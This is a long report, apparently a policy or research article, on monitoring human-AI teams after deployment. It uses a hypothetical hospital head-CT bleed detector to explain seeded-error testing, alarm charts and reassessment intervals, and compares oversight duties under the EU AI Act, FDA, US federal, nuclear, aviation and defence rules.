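| Silent run, three months | Nobody treating patients | The AI misses no more than 20 of about 150 bleeds, and none of the large ones |
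| First users, one month | Two experienced radiologists, on weekdays | The logs are complete, and staff have stopped the tool successfully in two rehearsals |
| Daytime use, three months | All ten radiologists, on weekdays | They accept no more than 9 of 60 seeded AI errors, and reading times for unflagged scans stay within 10% of the baseline |
| Full use | Everyone, on all shifts | Night shifts meet the same limits separately within six months, or the tool returns to daytime use |

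The hospital has to set the criteria in advance because by the third gate it will have paid for the tool, trained everyone and told the board that the launch is going well. If radiologists then accept 12 of the 60 errors, someone will suggest that this is close enough to pass.

A gate can separate good teams from bad ones more reliably when it uses more seeded cases. Suppose a good team accepts 10% of the AI's errors and a bad one accepts 25%. With 60 seeded cases and a limit of 9 accepted errors, the good team would pass about 93% of the time and the bad team between 4% and 5% of the time. With only 30 cases and a limit of 5, the good team would pass just as often, but the bad team's chance would rise to 20%. At 20 seeded cases a month, the hospital reaches 60 in three months.

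The AI misses about five bleeds a month, so finding enough cases to seed is manageable. Each old scan can go once to each of the ten radiologists, so 24 suitable scans would last a year. Seeding these and an equal number of cases the AI got right would add 8% to the number of scans read.

### Use: measures, owners, thresholds and responses

Hospitals often lack a plan for the months after launch. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology frequently depends on informal feedback from users, retrospective audits and reports of harm. Our hypothetical hospital would instead make someone responsible for each measure and decide in advance which results require a response.

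| Measure | Owner | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI errors in seeded cases | Head of radiology | The alarm chart reaches 4 | Look for a common scan type, shift or software version, and increase blind second readings |
| Bleeds found by blind second reading | Senior radiologist | Three missed bleeds in a month's sample of 100 reports | Correct the patients' reports at once, then review the AI's part in each miss |
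| Reading time and scans per session | Rota manager | More than 15% from the baseline for two weeks | Check staffing, then look at the seeded results for the same shifts |
| Share of scans the AI flags | Imaging IT lead | Outside the range seen in the silent run | Check scanners, file formats and software version |
| Detection in sessions without the AI | Head of radiology | Below the range recorded before launch, over three months | Schedule more unaided reading |
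| Staff reports of odd behaviour | Patient safety officer | Any output attached to the wrong patient | Stop the tool the same day |

Most of these thresholds call for an investigation, and only the last stops the tool automatically. If every alarm shut the tool down, staff would have a reason to set the thresholds too high to trigger.

The National Academies committee recommends that users and supervisors record erroneous, unusual or unexpected behaviour in a repository, and that someone analyse it routinely. It also says the US Air Force should create an AI maintenance workforce comparable to the one that maintains its aircraft. A hospital with one detector may need only part of one person's time for this work, but that person's contract has to include it.

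Random audits are already practical on a large scale. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, checked software that detects bleeding on head CT scans, using a random selection of urgent scans that 44 UK hospitals had sent to a remote reporting company. Audits have to select cases at random because reports of harm come mainly from errors that somebody noticed.

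Other software can help check an AI's answers on cases where nobody knows the right answer yet. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeds and compared their answers with those of a commercial detector on 2,919 head scans. When few of the five agreed with the detector, the radiologist had a reason to be less confident in its answer. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and at least one model disagreed with it on 454 of them. On the other 138, or 23% of its errors, all five models made the same mistake. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood.

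Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over days, weeks and months. A sudden change could reveal a problem with the scans or the detector long before anyone had confirmed diagnoses. It would not show that radiologists had stopped checking the detector's output, which the seeded cases are meant to detect.

### An alarm for seeded cases

The hospital needs a rule for deciding when a few bad results are more than bad luck. Waiting for a full year's total would be slow. Reacting to every accepted error would cause many false alarms, since even a good team accepts some. The cumulative sum chart, a tool from industrial quality control, keeps a running score that rises after bad results and falls after good ones.

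Suppose radiologists normally accept 10% of the AI's errors and the hospital wants to know quickly if this rises to 25%. Each seeded case is evidence for one rate or the other. An acceptance is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate. A rejection is 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 times as likely. To combine the evidence from several independent cases, one multiplies these ratios, or equivalently adds their natural logarithms:

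weight for an acceptance = ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.916

weight for a rejection = ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.182

The score starts at zero, and after each case

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

The chart signals when the score reaches a chosen limit, here 4. Nine cases might go like this:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
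| Score | 0 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.65 | 2.57 | 2.38 | 3.30 | 3.12 | 4.03 |

The floor at zero keeps past success from delaying detection of a new problem. Without it, the score would fall by an average of 0.072 per case at the normal 10% rate, reaching about −7 after 100 cases. If acceptance then rose to 25%, the score would have to climb 11 points instead of 4 before anyone was alerted.

At a 25% acceptance rate, the average change per case is 0.25 × 0.916 − 0.75 × 0.182 = 0.092. Dividing 4 by 0.092 gives a rough detection time of 43 seeded cases. The exact average is about 37 for a chart that starts at zero, mainly because the floor cancels the effect of some early rejections. The hospital can get a faster alarm by lowering the limit, but it will also get more false alarms. These figures come from exact calculations of the average number of cases for each limit, and the times assume 20 seeded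 AI errors a month.

| Limit | Average wait to detect a rise to 25% | Average wait between false alarms at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 cases (about 6 weeks) | 375 cases (about 19 months) |
| 4 | 37 cases (about 8 weeks) | 1,000 cases (just over 4 years) |
| 5 | 49 cases (about 11 weeks) | 3,200 cases (about 13 years) |

A limit of 3 looks sensible if a false alarm takes only an afternoon to check, but 4 is better if each alarm means taking radiologists off the rota to reread hundreds of scans.

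The chart is good at detecting the change it is set up for but much slower to detect smaller ones. If acceptance rose only to 15%, the average wait at a limit of 4 would be about 167 cases, or eight months. The chart also depends on an accurate baseline. Six acceptances in the 60 gate cases would suggest a normal rate of 10%, but the true rate could be between about 5% and 20%. If it had been 15% all along, the chart would raise a false alarm about every eight months. The hospital should therefore re-estimate the baseline as it collects more cases, without treating a gradual decline as normal.

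A chart for the whole department can also miss a change in one radiologist. If one of the ten began accepting half of the AI's errors, the department's rate would rise only from 10% to 14%. A separate chart for her would signal after about 11 seeded cases on average, which would take five to six months at two cases a month. If her rate rose only to 25%, the signal would take about a year and a half. Blind second readings of her reports would be a quicker way to check a suspicion.

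### Events that should trigger revalidation

Some changes justify testing again without waiting for an alarm. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in patient populations, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes of drift. Changes in staff and workload belong on that list too. The hospital only has to repeat the tests whose assumptions the change has put in doubt.

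| Event | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The AI fails on the scans where radiologists expect it to | Run both versions on archived scans, teach the new errors, and check that the seeded cases still contain AI errors |
| A new scanner or image format | Local scans resemble the tested ones | A short silent run on the new images |
| New radiologists | Users know where the AI is weak | The training sequence and 20 practice errors for each newcomer |
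| A new patient group | The AI and the team perform equally well on these patients | A silent run and an audit for that group |
| Scans per radiologist rise by 20% | Radiologists have time to disagree | Workload scores and extra seeded cases on the busiest shifts |
| New diagnostic criteria or reporting standards | The recorded answers are still correct | A review of the answers to the seeded cases |

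The hospital should decide how radiologists will read scans while it tests the AI. It can keep running the old version of the software during an update, and radiologists can read scans from a new scanner without the AI for a few weeks. If the number of scans rises suddenly because a neighbouring hospital has closed, the hospital may have to keep using the AI and add staff until it has the test results.

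A trigger works only if its owner hears about the event. The contract should require the provider to announce updates, and the rota manager needs to know that losing two radiologists is relevant to AI safety. Even then, people may not report a change because they don't realise it matters. Nobody in Toronto, for example, would have listed a switch from JPEG to PNG as a clinical event. Routine measures, such as the share of scans the AI flags, are meant to catch these unreported changes.

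### Two other accounts of the lifecycle

*The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses "lifecycle" to mean the growth of an AI's skill relative to human experts. At first, people supervise the AI. As it improves, they work with it as a partner, then enter a "zone of uncertainty" where it is unclear whether the person or the AI is better at a given case. Finally, the AI works with little supervision. The framework is conceptual, with examples from driving, aviation and medicine.

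The hospital's programme leaves open when to change the division of work. If the detector became clearly better than radiologists at recognising normal scans, having them read every one would waste their time and might make the results worse. Chignell and colleagues compare keeping people in charge when the AI is better to a statistical error. They regard it as a mistake, just as handing over too early is. They advise caution about handing over and, like Li and colleagues, want organisations to introduce AI in stages.

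But they treat human ability as roughly constant in the short term while the AI improves. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that people's unaided performance may fall within months, although the study could not establish the cause. If it does, the AI could appear to have achieved mastery partly because its users got worse. The hospital can guard against this by comparing the AI with radiologists' performance before launch as well as their performance now. It should also be ready to move a trusted detector back to the supervision stage, which a new scanner could make necessary overnight.

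In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with eight AI experts and the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot. They concluded that human oversight was more a recurring task spread across development than a single checkpoint. People negotiated who had authority according to their expertise and the situation, often going beyond their formal roles.

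These findings support the idea that oversight in practice doesn't fit into one approval meeting, but they aren't evidence that spreading it out makes a system safer. The sample was small, the accounts were the participants' own, and the diaries stopped at an internal trial and preparation for deployment. The finding about authority is a useful warning for a hospital whose plan lists an owner for each responsibility. If radiologists always take problems to the one colleague who understands the software, she may be the person overseeing it in practice, and the plan should give her the time and power to act.

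### Sending findings back to design

In that study, a finding also led the developers to change the chatbot's design. The first version retrieved answers from the company's manuals, but its replies often differed from how support staff solved problems. The developers rebuilt it around procedures written by people and gave support staff a tool for updating topics and recording questions the chatbot could not answer.

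A hospital that buys its AI can change its own user training, staffing, thresholds and rules, but only the provider can retrain the model or redesign the screen. The hospital therefore needs an agreement with the provider on who receives its findings, how soon they must reply and what the hospital may do if they don't. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a UK project that used its shadow-mode results to choose configuration settings and prepare the formal safety case for the tool.

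Lee pairs each measure with a design change to consider when the result is bad. If radiologists accept too many of the AI's errors, the hospital could add those errors to the training set, specify cases where the AI should not be used, or require a second check for high-risk cases. If they reject advice that would have corrected their own mistakes, they may need more examples of what the AI does well. If they are slow to override the AI, the screen may make overriding too much work.

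Suppose the alarm chart signals in March, and the head of radiology finds that most of the accepted errors are faint bleeds in scans taken after surgery. She updates the calibration card and tells radiologists to disregard the AI on those scans. She also reports the pattern to the provider, and the provider's next version of the AI marks such scans as ones it can't read reliably. The hospital then corrects the assumption, in the original list, that the AI works equally well on all adult patients. It tests the change on new seeded cases because, as in Toronto, the cases that exposed the fault can't also show that the repair works.

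Some findings should lead the hospital to stop using the tool. If radiologists still accept a quarter of the AI's errors after two rounds of changes, the hospital may do better without it. That limit should be set at the design stage, before anyone grows attached to the tool.

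## What do regulators require after approval?

A hospital that followed this programme would do more than most regulators require. European and US rules generally call for an evaluation before an AI system goes into use and some kind of monitoring afterwards. But the monitoring often covers only the software, not the people who work with it.

### The AI Act: designing for oversight

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants. The head CT detector would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

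The Act first addresses human oversight through design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Before selling the system, the provider must identify suitable oversight measures and either build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

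The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware of" automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the legal effects of this requirement, including the Act's uneven division of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. A provider can make overseers aware of the bias with a manual page or a training video, but awareness may not change what they do. Even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong.

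For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately before the deployer acts on it. This rule applies for as long as the system is in use, although EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum. But like a radiologist's signature, the two verifications do not show how often the reviewers would catch an error.

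### The AI Act: duties of the deployer

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page in May 2026, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must promptly tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use.

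Deployers do this monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider has a lot of influence over what they check. If the provider instructs a hospital to confirm each month that scans arrive in the right format, the hospital could comply without ever finding out whether its radiologists catch the AI's misses. The provider could write seeded cases into the instructions instead, but it might hesitate because this would make its product look more laborious than a competitor's.

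Article 26 could also be read more strictly. Overseers need competence and support, and the hospital can hardly claim that they have both if their unaided detection has fallen by a fifth or they have a minute for each scan. On this reading, the hospital would have to keep checking its people as well as its software, though Article 26 does not say how or how often.

Advice to companies has focused on paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, her authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the AI behaves abnormally. These records would help an investigator after a missed bleed, but a hospital could have all of them without knowing how many AI errors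 the reviewer catches or how many scans she reads in a night.

Under the EU AI Act, banks and other financial institutions fulfill their duty to monitor an AI system if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules and the bank determine whether anyone checks how loan officers respond to an AI credit score.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for studying changes in behaviour. A hospital that launched its detector in January and deleted each log after six months would have lost its January records by August, so it could not compare its radiologists' first month with the same month a year later. But Article 26 requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which might be longer, and it does not prevent the hospital from saving summary figures.

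### The AI Act: monitoring by the provider

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they sell them. The European Commission's *Article 72* page, which includes the 2026 changes, says that a provider must actively collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets a list of requirements elsewhere in the Act.

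Article 14 is on that list, so a provider should arguably check whether people can still oversee its system effectively, which would require data on their behaviour. But Article 72's description of what to analyse mentions performance and, where relevant, interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page, which gives the Act's explanation of the duty, adds other devices and software. Neither text mentions interaction with users. A provider that wanted to do the minimum could reasonably claim that tracking the model's accuracy satisfies the duty.

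These invented figures show what such a provider could miss. The hospital sees 600 bleeds a year, and its radiologists accept every bleed that the AI flags. By the third year, the radiologists have more scans to read, and they search the unflagged ones less carefully.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds on the scans | 600 | 600 |
| Bleeds the AI finds | 540 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Bleeds the AI misses but radiologists find | 54 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
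| Bleeds that nobody finds | 6 | 24 |
| Bleeds in the signed reports | 594 | 576 |
| The AI's detection rate, judged by the signed reports | 540/594 = 90.9% | 540/576 = 93.8% |

The team misses four times as many bleeds as before, while the AI performs the same. A provider that knew which scans truly showed bleeds would report a steady 90%. If it relied on the radiologists' signed reports instead, which is much cheaper, the AI would appear to improve as the radiologists got worse, because the bleeds they overlook drop out of the count.

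Under the narrow reading of Article 72, this provider has done the required monitoring. The hospital may also have met the literal requirements of Article 26 by using trained radiologists, keeping logs and naming a person in charge. Seeded cases or blind second readings would expose the decline, but neither article specifically requires them.

The Commission could encourage providers to monitor how users respond to the system's errors. The Act originally gave it the power to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The template could include a section on users' responses to errors, but providers would be free to leave it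 out.

### The AI Act: serious incidents

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial guide to Article 73, gives the usual deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and two days in certain cases. Providers must report once they establish a causal link between the AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

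The AI Act asked the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on reporting serious incidents. The Commission published a draft for consultation that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable.

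Incident reports are a poor way to detect a gradual loss of vigilance. In the example above, the radiologists and the AI both missed 6 bleeds in the first year and 24 in the third, but each of the 24 would look like misses that had happened before. Before anyone can file a report, someone also has to discover the missed bleed and connect it to the AI, which is hard when the AI gave no alert.

The Act limits this duty where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. Medical devices have their own incident-reporting system, which would cover most missed bleeds, but an investigator working under that system would face the same difficulty.

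### When the European duties begin

As of October 2026, the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

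Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which is not mentioned in the postponement. However, they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems have been postponed, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect until the later dates. Until then, existing medical device law still requires manufacturers to monitor their products.

Some products will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, a private hospital might buy a detector in 2030 that is exempt because the first unit went on sale in 2027. The detector would stay exempt even if the hospital halved the number of radiologists using it, although this might make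 the team much less safe.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that applied to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty burdened companies, especially small ones. The requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems is separate from this duty.

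The Omnibus moves most of the rules for AI in machinery into EU machinery law. It requires the Commission to carry over the design requirements and the providers' duties to monitor products and report incidents. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, so a factory may have no equivalent duty under machinery law to assign trained and supported overseers, although workplace safety law would still apply.

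Medical devices could also end up under different rules. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the law on medical devices and amend the list of product laws attached to the AI Act. Hospitals should watch whether any such change keeps the AI Act's duties for deployers, because those come closest to covering the people who use the tool.

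### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA recommends user testing before approval. After approval, the agency's rules mainly concern the device and its manufacturer. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and they need the agency's permission to make significant changes.

AI developers often want to update their models, so Congress authorised the FDA to approve some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

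These plans extend a one-time assessment to software versions that don't exist yet. For head CT, a plan might let the provider retrain its detector on new scans if the new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one. The hypothetical update described earlier would easily pass this test, even though it made the team as a whole miss more bleeds. A better plan would require the provider to list the new version's errors for users, and to test both versions with radiologists whenever the pattern of errors changed substantially.

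The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, including how manufacturers plan to monitor performance after sale. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, describes a wider shift at the agency from proposing a new approval route for algorithms that adapt towards detailed recommendations covering a product's whole life.

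The FDA has also asked for help with evaluating how users affect a device's performance. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) is a request for public comments, which closed on 1 December 2025. In it, the FDA says that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It lists user behaviour and how the device fits into people's work among the things that can affect a device in practice.

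Two of the 15 questions in the FDA's request are specifically about human-AI interaction. They cover how patterns of use influence performance over time, and which design features, training and communication keep use safe as systems change. Most of the rest concern measures, data, monitoring methods and responses to declining performance. The request states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It shows that the FDA recognised the problem in 2025 and was still looking for methods that hospitals already used on a large scale.

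### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have a more explicit duty to check on the people who use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the director of the White House budget office, set minimum practices for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies have a year from April 2025 to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely stop using any such AI that does not comply.

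If a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital were to use the bleeding detector, the department would first have to test it and write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in the tool's development would review. The assessment has to include a schedule for reassessing the tool, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

After launch, the department would have to check for harmful effects on the performance and security of the "AI functionality". That phrase refers to the software, but the monitoring must also detect changes in the context of use, which could include a new rota or a different mix of patients. Under a separate requirement, agencies must ensure that operators receive "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage its risks.

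The memorandum leaves each agency to decide how often to train its operators and doesn't specify what the assessments should measure. A yearly quiz about the detector's limitations might satisfy it. A set of scans with planted AI errors would too, and would show much more about what radiologists do. The memorandum does not mention workload.

Small, short pilots are exempt from these requirements if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, although agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work, but must certify each year that the waiver is still justified.

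A more important question is whether the AI counts as a principal basis for the decision. The department might argue that the detector does not, because a radiologist reads every scan and decides for herself. Under the memorandum, however, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so her presence would not settle the question. The department could make its argument most easily where everyone trusted the radiologist's check, but nobody would know whether that trust was justified without testing her.

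### Nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a well-developed model for checking people and technology together, though it was not written for AI. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), also called NUREG-0711, sets out the criteria NRC staff use to review how a plant's designers have accounted for its operators. The model combines one large test before operation with monitoring for the rest of the plant's life.

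The large test is an integrated system validation. Crews work through normal operations and emergencies in a simulator that reproduces the control room, including its noise and lighting. No one who helped design the system may run the test. The crews must resemble those who will work at the plant, so the company should not pick its best performers or people who took part in earlier evaluations.

The NRC wants the company to test the smallest, normal and largest crews, as well as handovers between shifts. The company measures how the plant behaves, how quickly and accurately people do their tasks, and their workload. It also measures situation awareness, which is how well their understanding of the plant matches its real condition. It has to specify beforehand which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. One aim is to find workloads that keep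 operators alert without overburdening them.

The validation also has to test assumptions about what operators will do in an emergency, with the full set of alarms that Boeing's simulator tests left out.

After validation, the company monitors human performance, starting when it first loads fuel into the reactor. It has to show that people keep the skills they need, that changes to equipment or procedures have not worsened their performance, and that performance remains at the acceptable level established in the validation. It should monitor the actions most important to safety more closely, and find any decline before it endangers the plant. The NRC says it does not intend plants to repeat the full validation periodically.

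Much of this evidence can come from work the plant already does, such as regular training in the simulator. When performance falls, the company has to find the cause, correct it and watch for trends. A modification that changes people's tasks or workload needs a new validation, but a minor one may not. NRC inspectors can examine the programme during routine inspections.

A hospital that follows its launch trial with monthly seeded cases is using a smaller version of this arrangement. The NRC can expect more because nuclear operators need a licence and train regularly in simulators, while most radiology departments have nothing similar. The NRC model requires workload measurements during validation but does not list them separately in the later monitoring. It is a set of criteria for reviewers, so it contains no evidence that plants with better monitoring have fewer accidents.

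### Aviation and defence

The AI Act affects civil aviation only indirectly. It requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the existing system for certifying aircraft. The European Parliament and Council made a technical correction in 2026 so that this requirement covers all the relevant parts of aviation law.

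The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the detailed work, and in November 2025 it published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA divides AI into three levels and calls the middle one "human-AI teaming", between software that assists a person and more advanced automation. Within this level, it distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI carries out set tasks towards a person's goal, from collaboration, in which the person and the AI work on a problem together. The levels are useful because a collision-prediction tool that only displays a warning needs different checks from one that negotiates a new route with the controller. A classification made before approval could become outdated if controllers began accepting every warning without looking at the radar.

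US defence systems have separate rules. The memorandum for federal agencies excludes national security systems and refers to other policies, including the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive's January 2023 version requires realistic testing before forces use such a weapon and further testing when the system changes, including through machine learning. Military leaders must also periodically review training and procedures so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

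Testing again after a change would partly address the National Academies committee's complaint that the department tested systems in stages and then stopped. However, the directive covers weapons, and many military human-AI teams do other work, such as analysing images or planning supplies. Its periodic review covers what operators learn, but it does not require regular tests of how well they detect the system's errors in service.

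### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Before use | Afterwards | Do continuing duties cover people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider | Design the system for effective oversight | Monitor performance and compliance; report serious incidents | Arguably, through continuing compliance with Article 14 |
| EU AI Act, deployer | Assign competent overseers with authority and support | Monitor the system's operation; keep logs | Yes, but with no required measure of reliance or workload |
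| US medical devices | Show that the device is safe and effective, with user testing where misuse could cause serious harm | Report harm; make only permitted changes | Mostly no; the FDA asked for advice on this in 2025 |
| US federal agencies | Test the AI and assess its impact | Monitor the AI; reassess periodically | Yes, through periodic training and assessment, in a form each agency chooses |
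| US nuclear plants | Validate crews and control room together, including workload | Monitor human performance for the life of the plant | Yes, measured against the level set in the validation |
| European civil aviation | Certify under aviation law | Continue under aviation safety law | Depends on the AI specifications that EASA proposed in 2025 |
| US autonomous weapons | Test under realistic conditions | Test again after changes; review training | Yes for training, with no regular test of error detection |

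### Reasons for monitoring only the product

Regulators have some good reasons to concentrate on the software. A provider may sell the same detector to hundreds of hospitals, so one report on its accuracy can protect patients in all of them. Hospitals differ in their staff and working methods, and a small one might struggle to run a seeded-case programme. Professional bodies and hospital inspectors already supervise doctors.

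The device regulator and the professional body examine the AI and the radiologist separately. A radiologist who is excellent on her own may be careless when she works with the AI, and neither body would necessarily notice.

Measuring people for a regulator can also backfire. If radiologists could lose their licences over their scores on seeded cases, they would have a strong reason to look for those cases, and managers would have a reason to choose easy ones. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking only for department-wide results, along with the number of cases and an explanation of how the hospital chose them.

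Such a requirement could be as brief as having providers report two numbers in the Commission's voluntary template, how many planted AI errors users faced and how many they caught. In the earlier example, those numbers would have shown that the radiologists went from catching about 90% of the AI's misses to about 60%, while the accuracy report showed the AI improving.

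## How often should a team be reassessed, and is it worth the cost?

European and US rules mostly leave hospitals and providers to decide how often to check a team. More frequent checks take more skilled staff time but reduce how long undetected problems can harm patients. A hospital that can estimate both effects, even roughly, can work out a sensible interval.

### The argument for repeating an assessment

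The case for assessing a team again after launch depends on five claims:

1. The team can become less safe after the first assessment.
2. People would not notice this soon enough in their ordinary work.
3. Another assessment would probably detect it.
4. Someone would respond, and the response would reduce the harm.
5. The harm avoided would be worth more than the assessment costs.

Someone who favors assessing a team only once can agree that teams change and still argue that a particular team changes too rarely or too little to justify the expense of reassessing it.

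The studies of drivers, endoscopists and software updates make it plausible that teams become less safe, but they don't show how often this happens. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical review for laboratories, cites Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of AI model and dataset. The review warns that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse, and it describes decline as a potential risk, not an inevitable event. One COVID-19 diagnostic AI, described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, held up reasonably well. Its AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. These results cover only the software, not changes in the people who use it.

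People are less likely to notice a decline in performance on their own in work such as radiology, where they seldom learn of their errors. A reassessment has to measure whatever changed, which may be the people rather than the software.

The claim that someone will respond usefully has the least direct evidence. Uber had video of its test drivers but failed to act on what it could have shown. The claim about cost is easier to examine because it is partly arithmetic.

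### A simple interval

Suppose harmful changes arise at an average rate of *r* a year, and each costs *h* a year until someone finds and corrects it. The hospital checks the team every *T* years. Each check costs *C* and finds all the harmful changes since the last one.

A change is equally likely to arise at any time between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, *T*/2. The hospital can expect *r* changes a year, each costing *h* × *T*/2, and it pays for 1/*T* checks a year. Therefore

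yearly cost = *C*/*T* + *rhT*/2

A longer interval saves money on checks but lets more harm accumulate. The yearly cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

−*C*/*T*² + *rh*/2 = 0

*T* = √(2*C*/(*rh*))

Say a harmful change arises once every two years (*r* = 0.5) and costs €40,000 a year, and a check takes 40 hours of skilled work at €125 an hour (*C* = €5,000). The best interval is √(10,000/20,000) = 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months. The hospital would then spend about €7,100 a year on checks and lose about the same amount to changes it had not yet found. If each change did four times as much harm, the best interval would only halve, to about 4.2 months, because of the square root.

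It also makes the formula less sensitive to errors in its inputs. An interval *k* times as long as the best one costs (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the minimum, so checking twice or half as often as is best raises the yearly cost by 25%. A hospital that misjudges *h* by a factor of four will choose an interval that is wrong by a factor of two, which raises its yearly cost by the same 25%. This is reassuring because nobody can estimate *r* or *h* very accurately.

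The formula assumes that each change adds its own harm. If a second change adds no further harm, perhaps because radiologists are already skimming the scans it affects, the formula is accurate only when *rT* is small. In the first example *rT* is 0.35, and an exact calculation gives an interval of 9.7 months instead of 8.5, but the yearly costs of the two intervals differ by less than 1%. The formula also works for a gradual decline. If the yearly cost of harm grows steadily by *g* each year until a check corrects it, *g* replaces *rh*.

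For the head CT team, an *h* of €40,000 a year is probably much too low. In the earlier example of radiologists who gradually stopped searching unflagged scans, the team missed 24 bleeds a year instead of 6, so this figure values each of the 18 extra misses at about €2,200. Many small bleeds heal without treatment, but some kill, so the hospital might reasonably value the average miss at €50,000. Then *h* is €900,000 a year and the best interval is about eight weeks. Any interval staff choose implies a price for a missed bleed, though they may dislike setting one.

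*C* is easier to estimate but also easy to understate. IHI, a US organisation that works to improve health care, recommends tracking what happens to patients as well as the model's statistical performance. It describes linking AI predictions to later clinical events as resource-intensive. A check that includes this work could cost several times €5,000.

### When one check is enough, and when to measure constantly

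The formula gives very different answers for different teams. All the figures below are invented.

| Team and check | Harmful changes a year | Yearly cost of an unnoticed change | Cost of a check | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital in the first example | 0.5 | €40,000 | €5,000 | 8.5 months |
| Clerks who use AI to draft appointment letters | 0.1 | €2,000 | €5,000 | 7 years |
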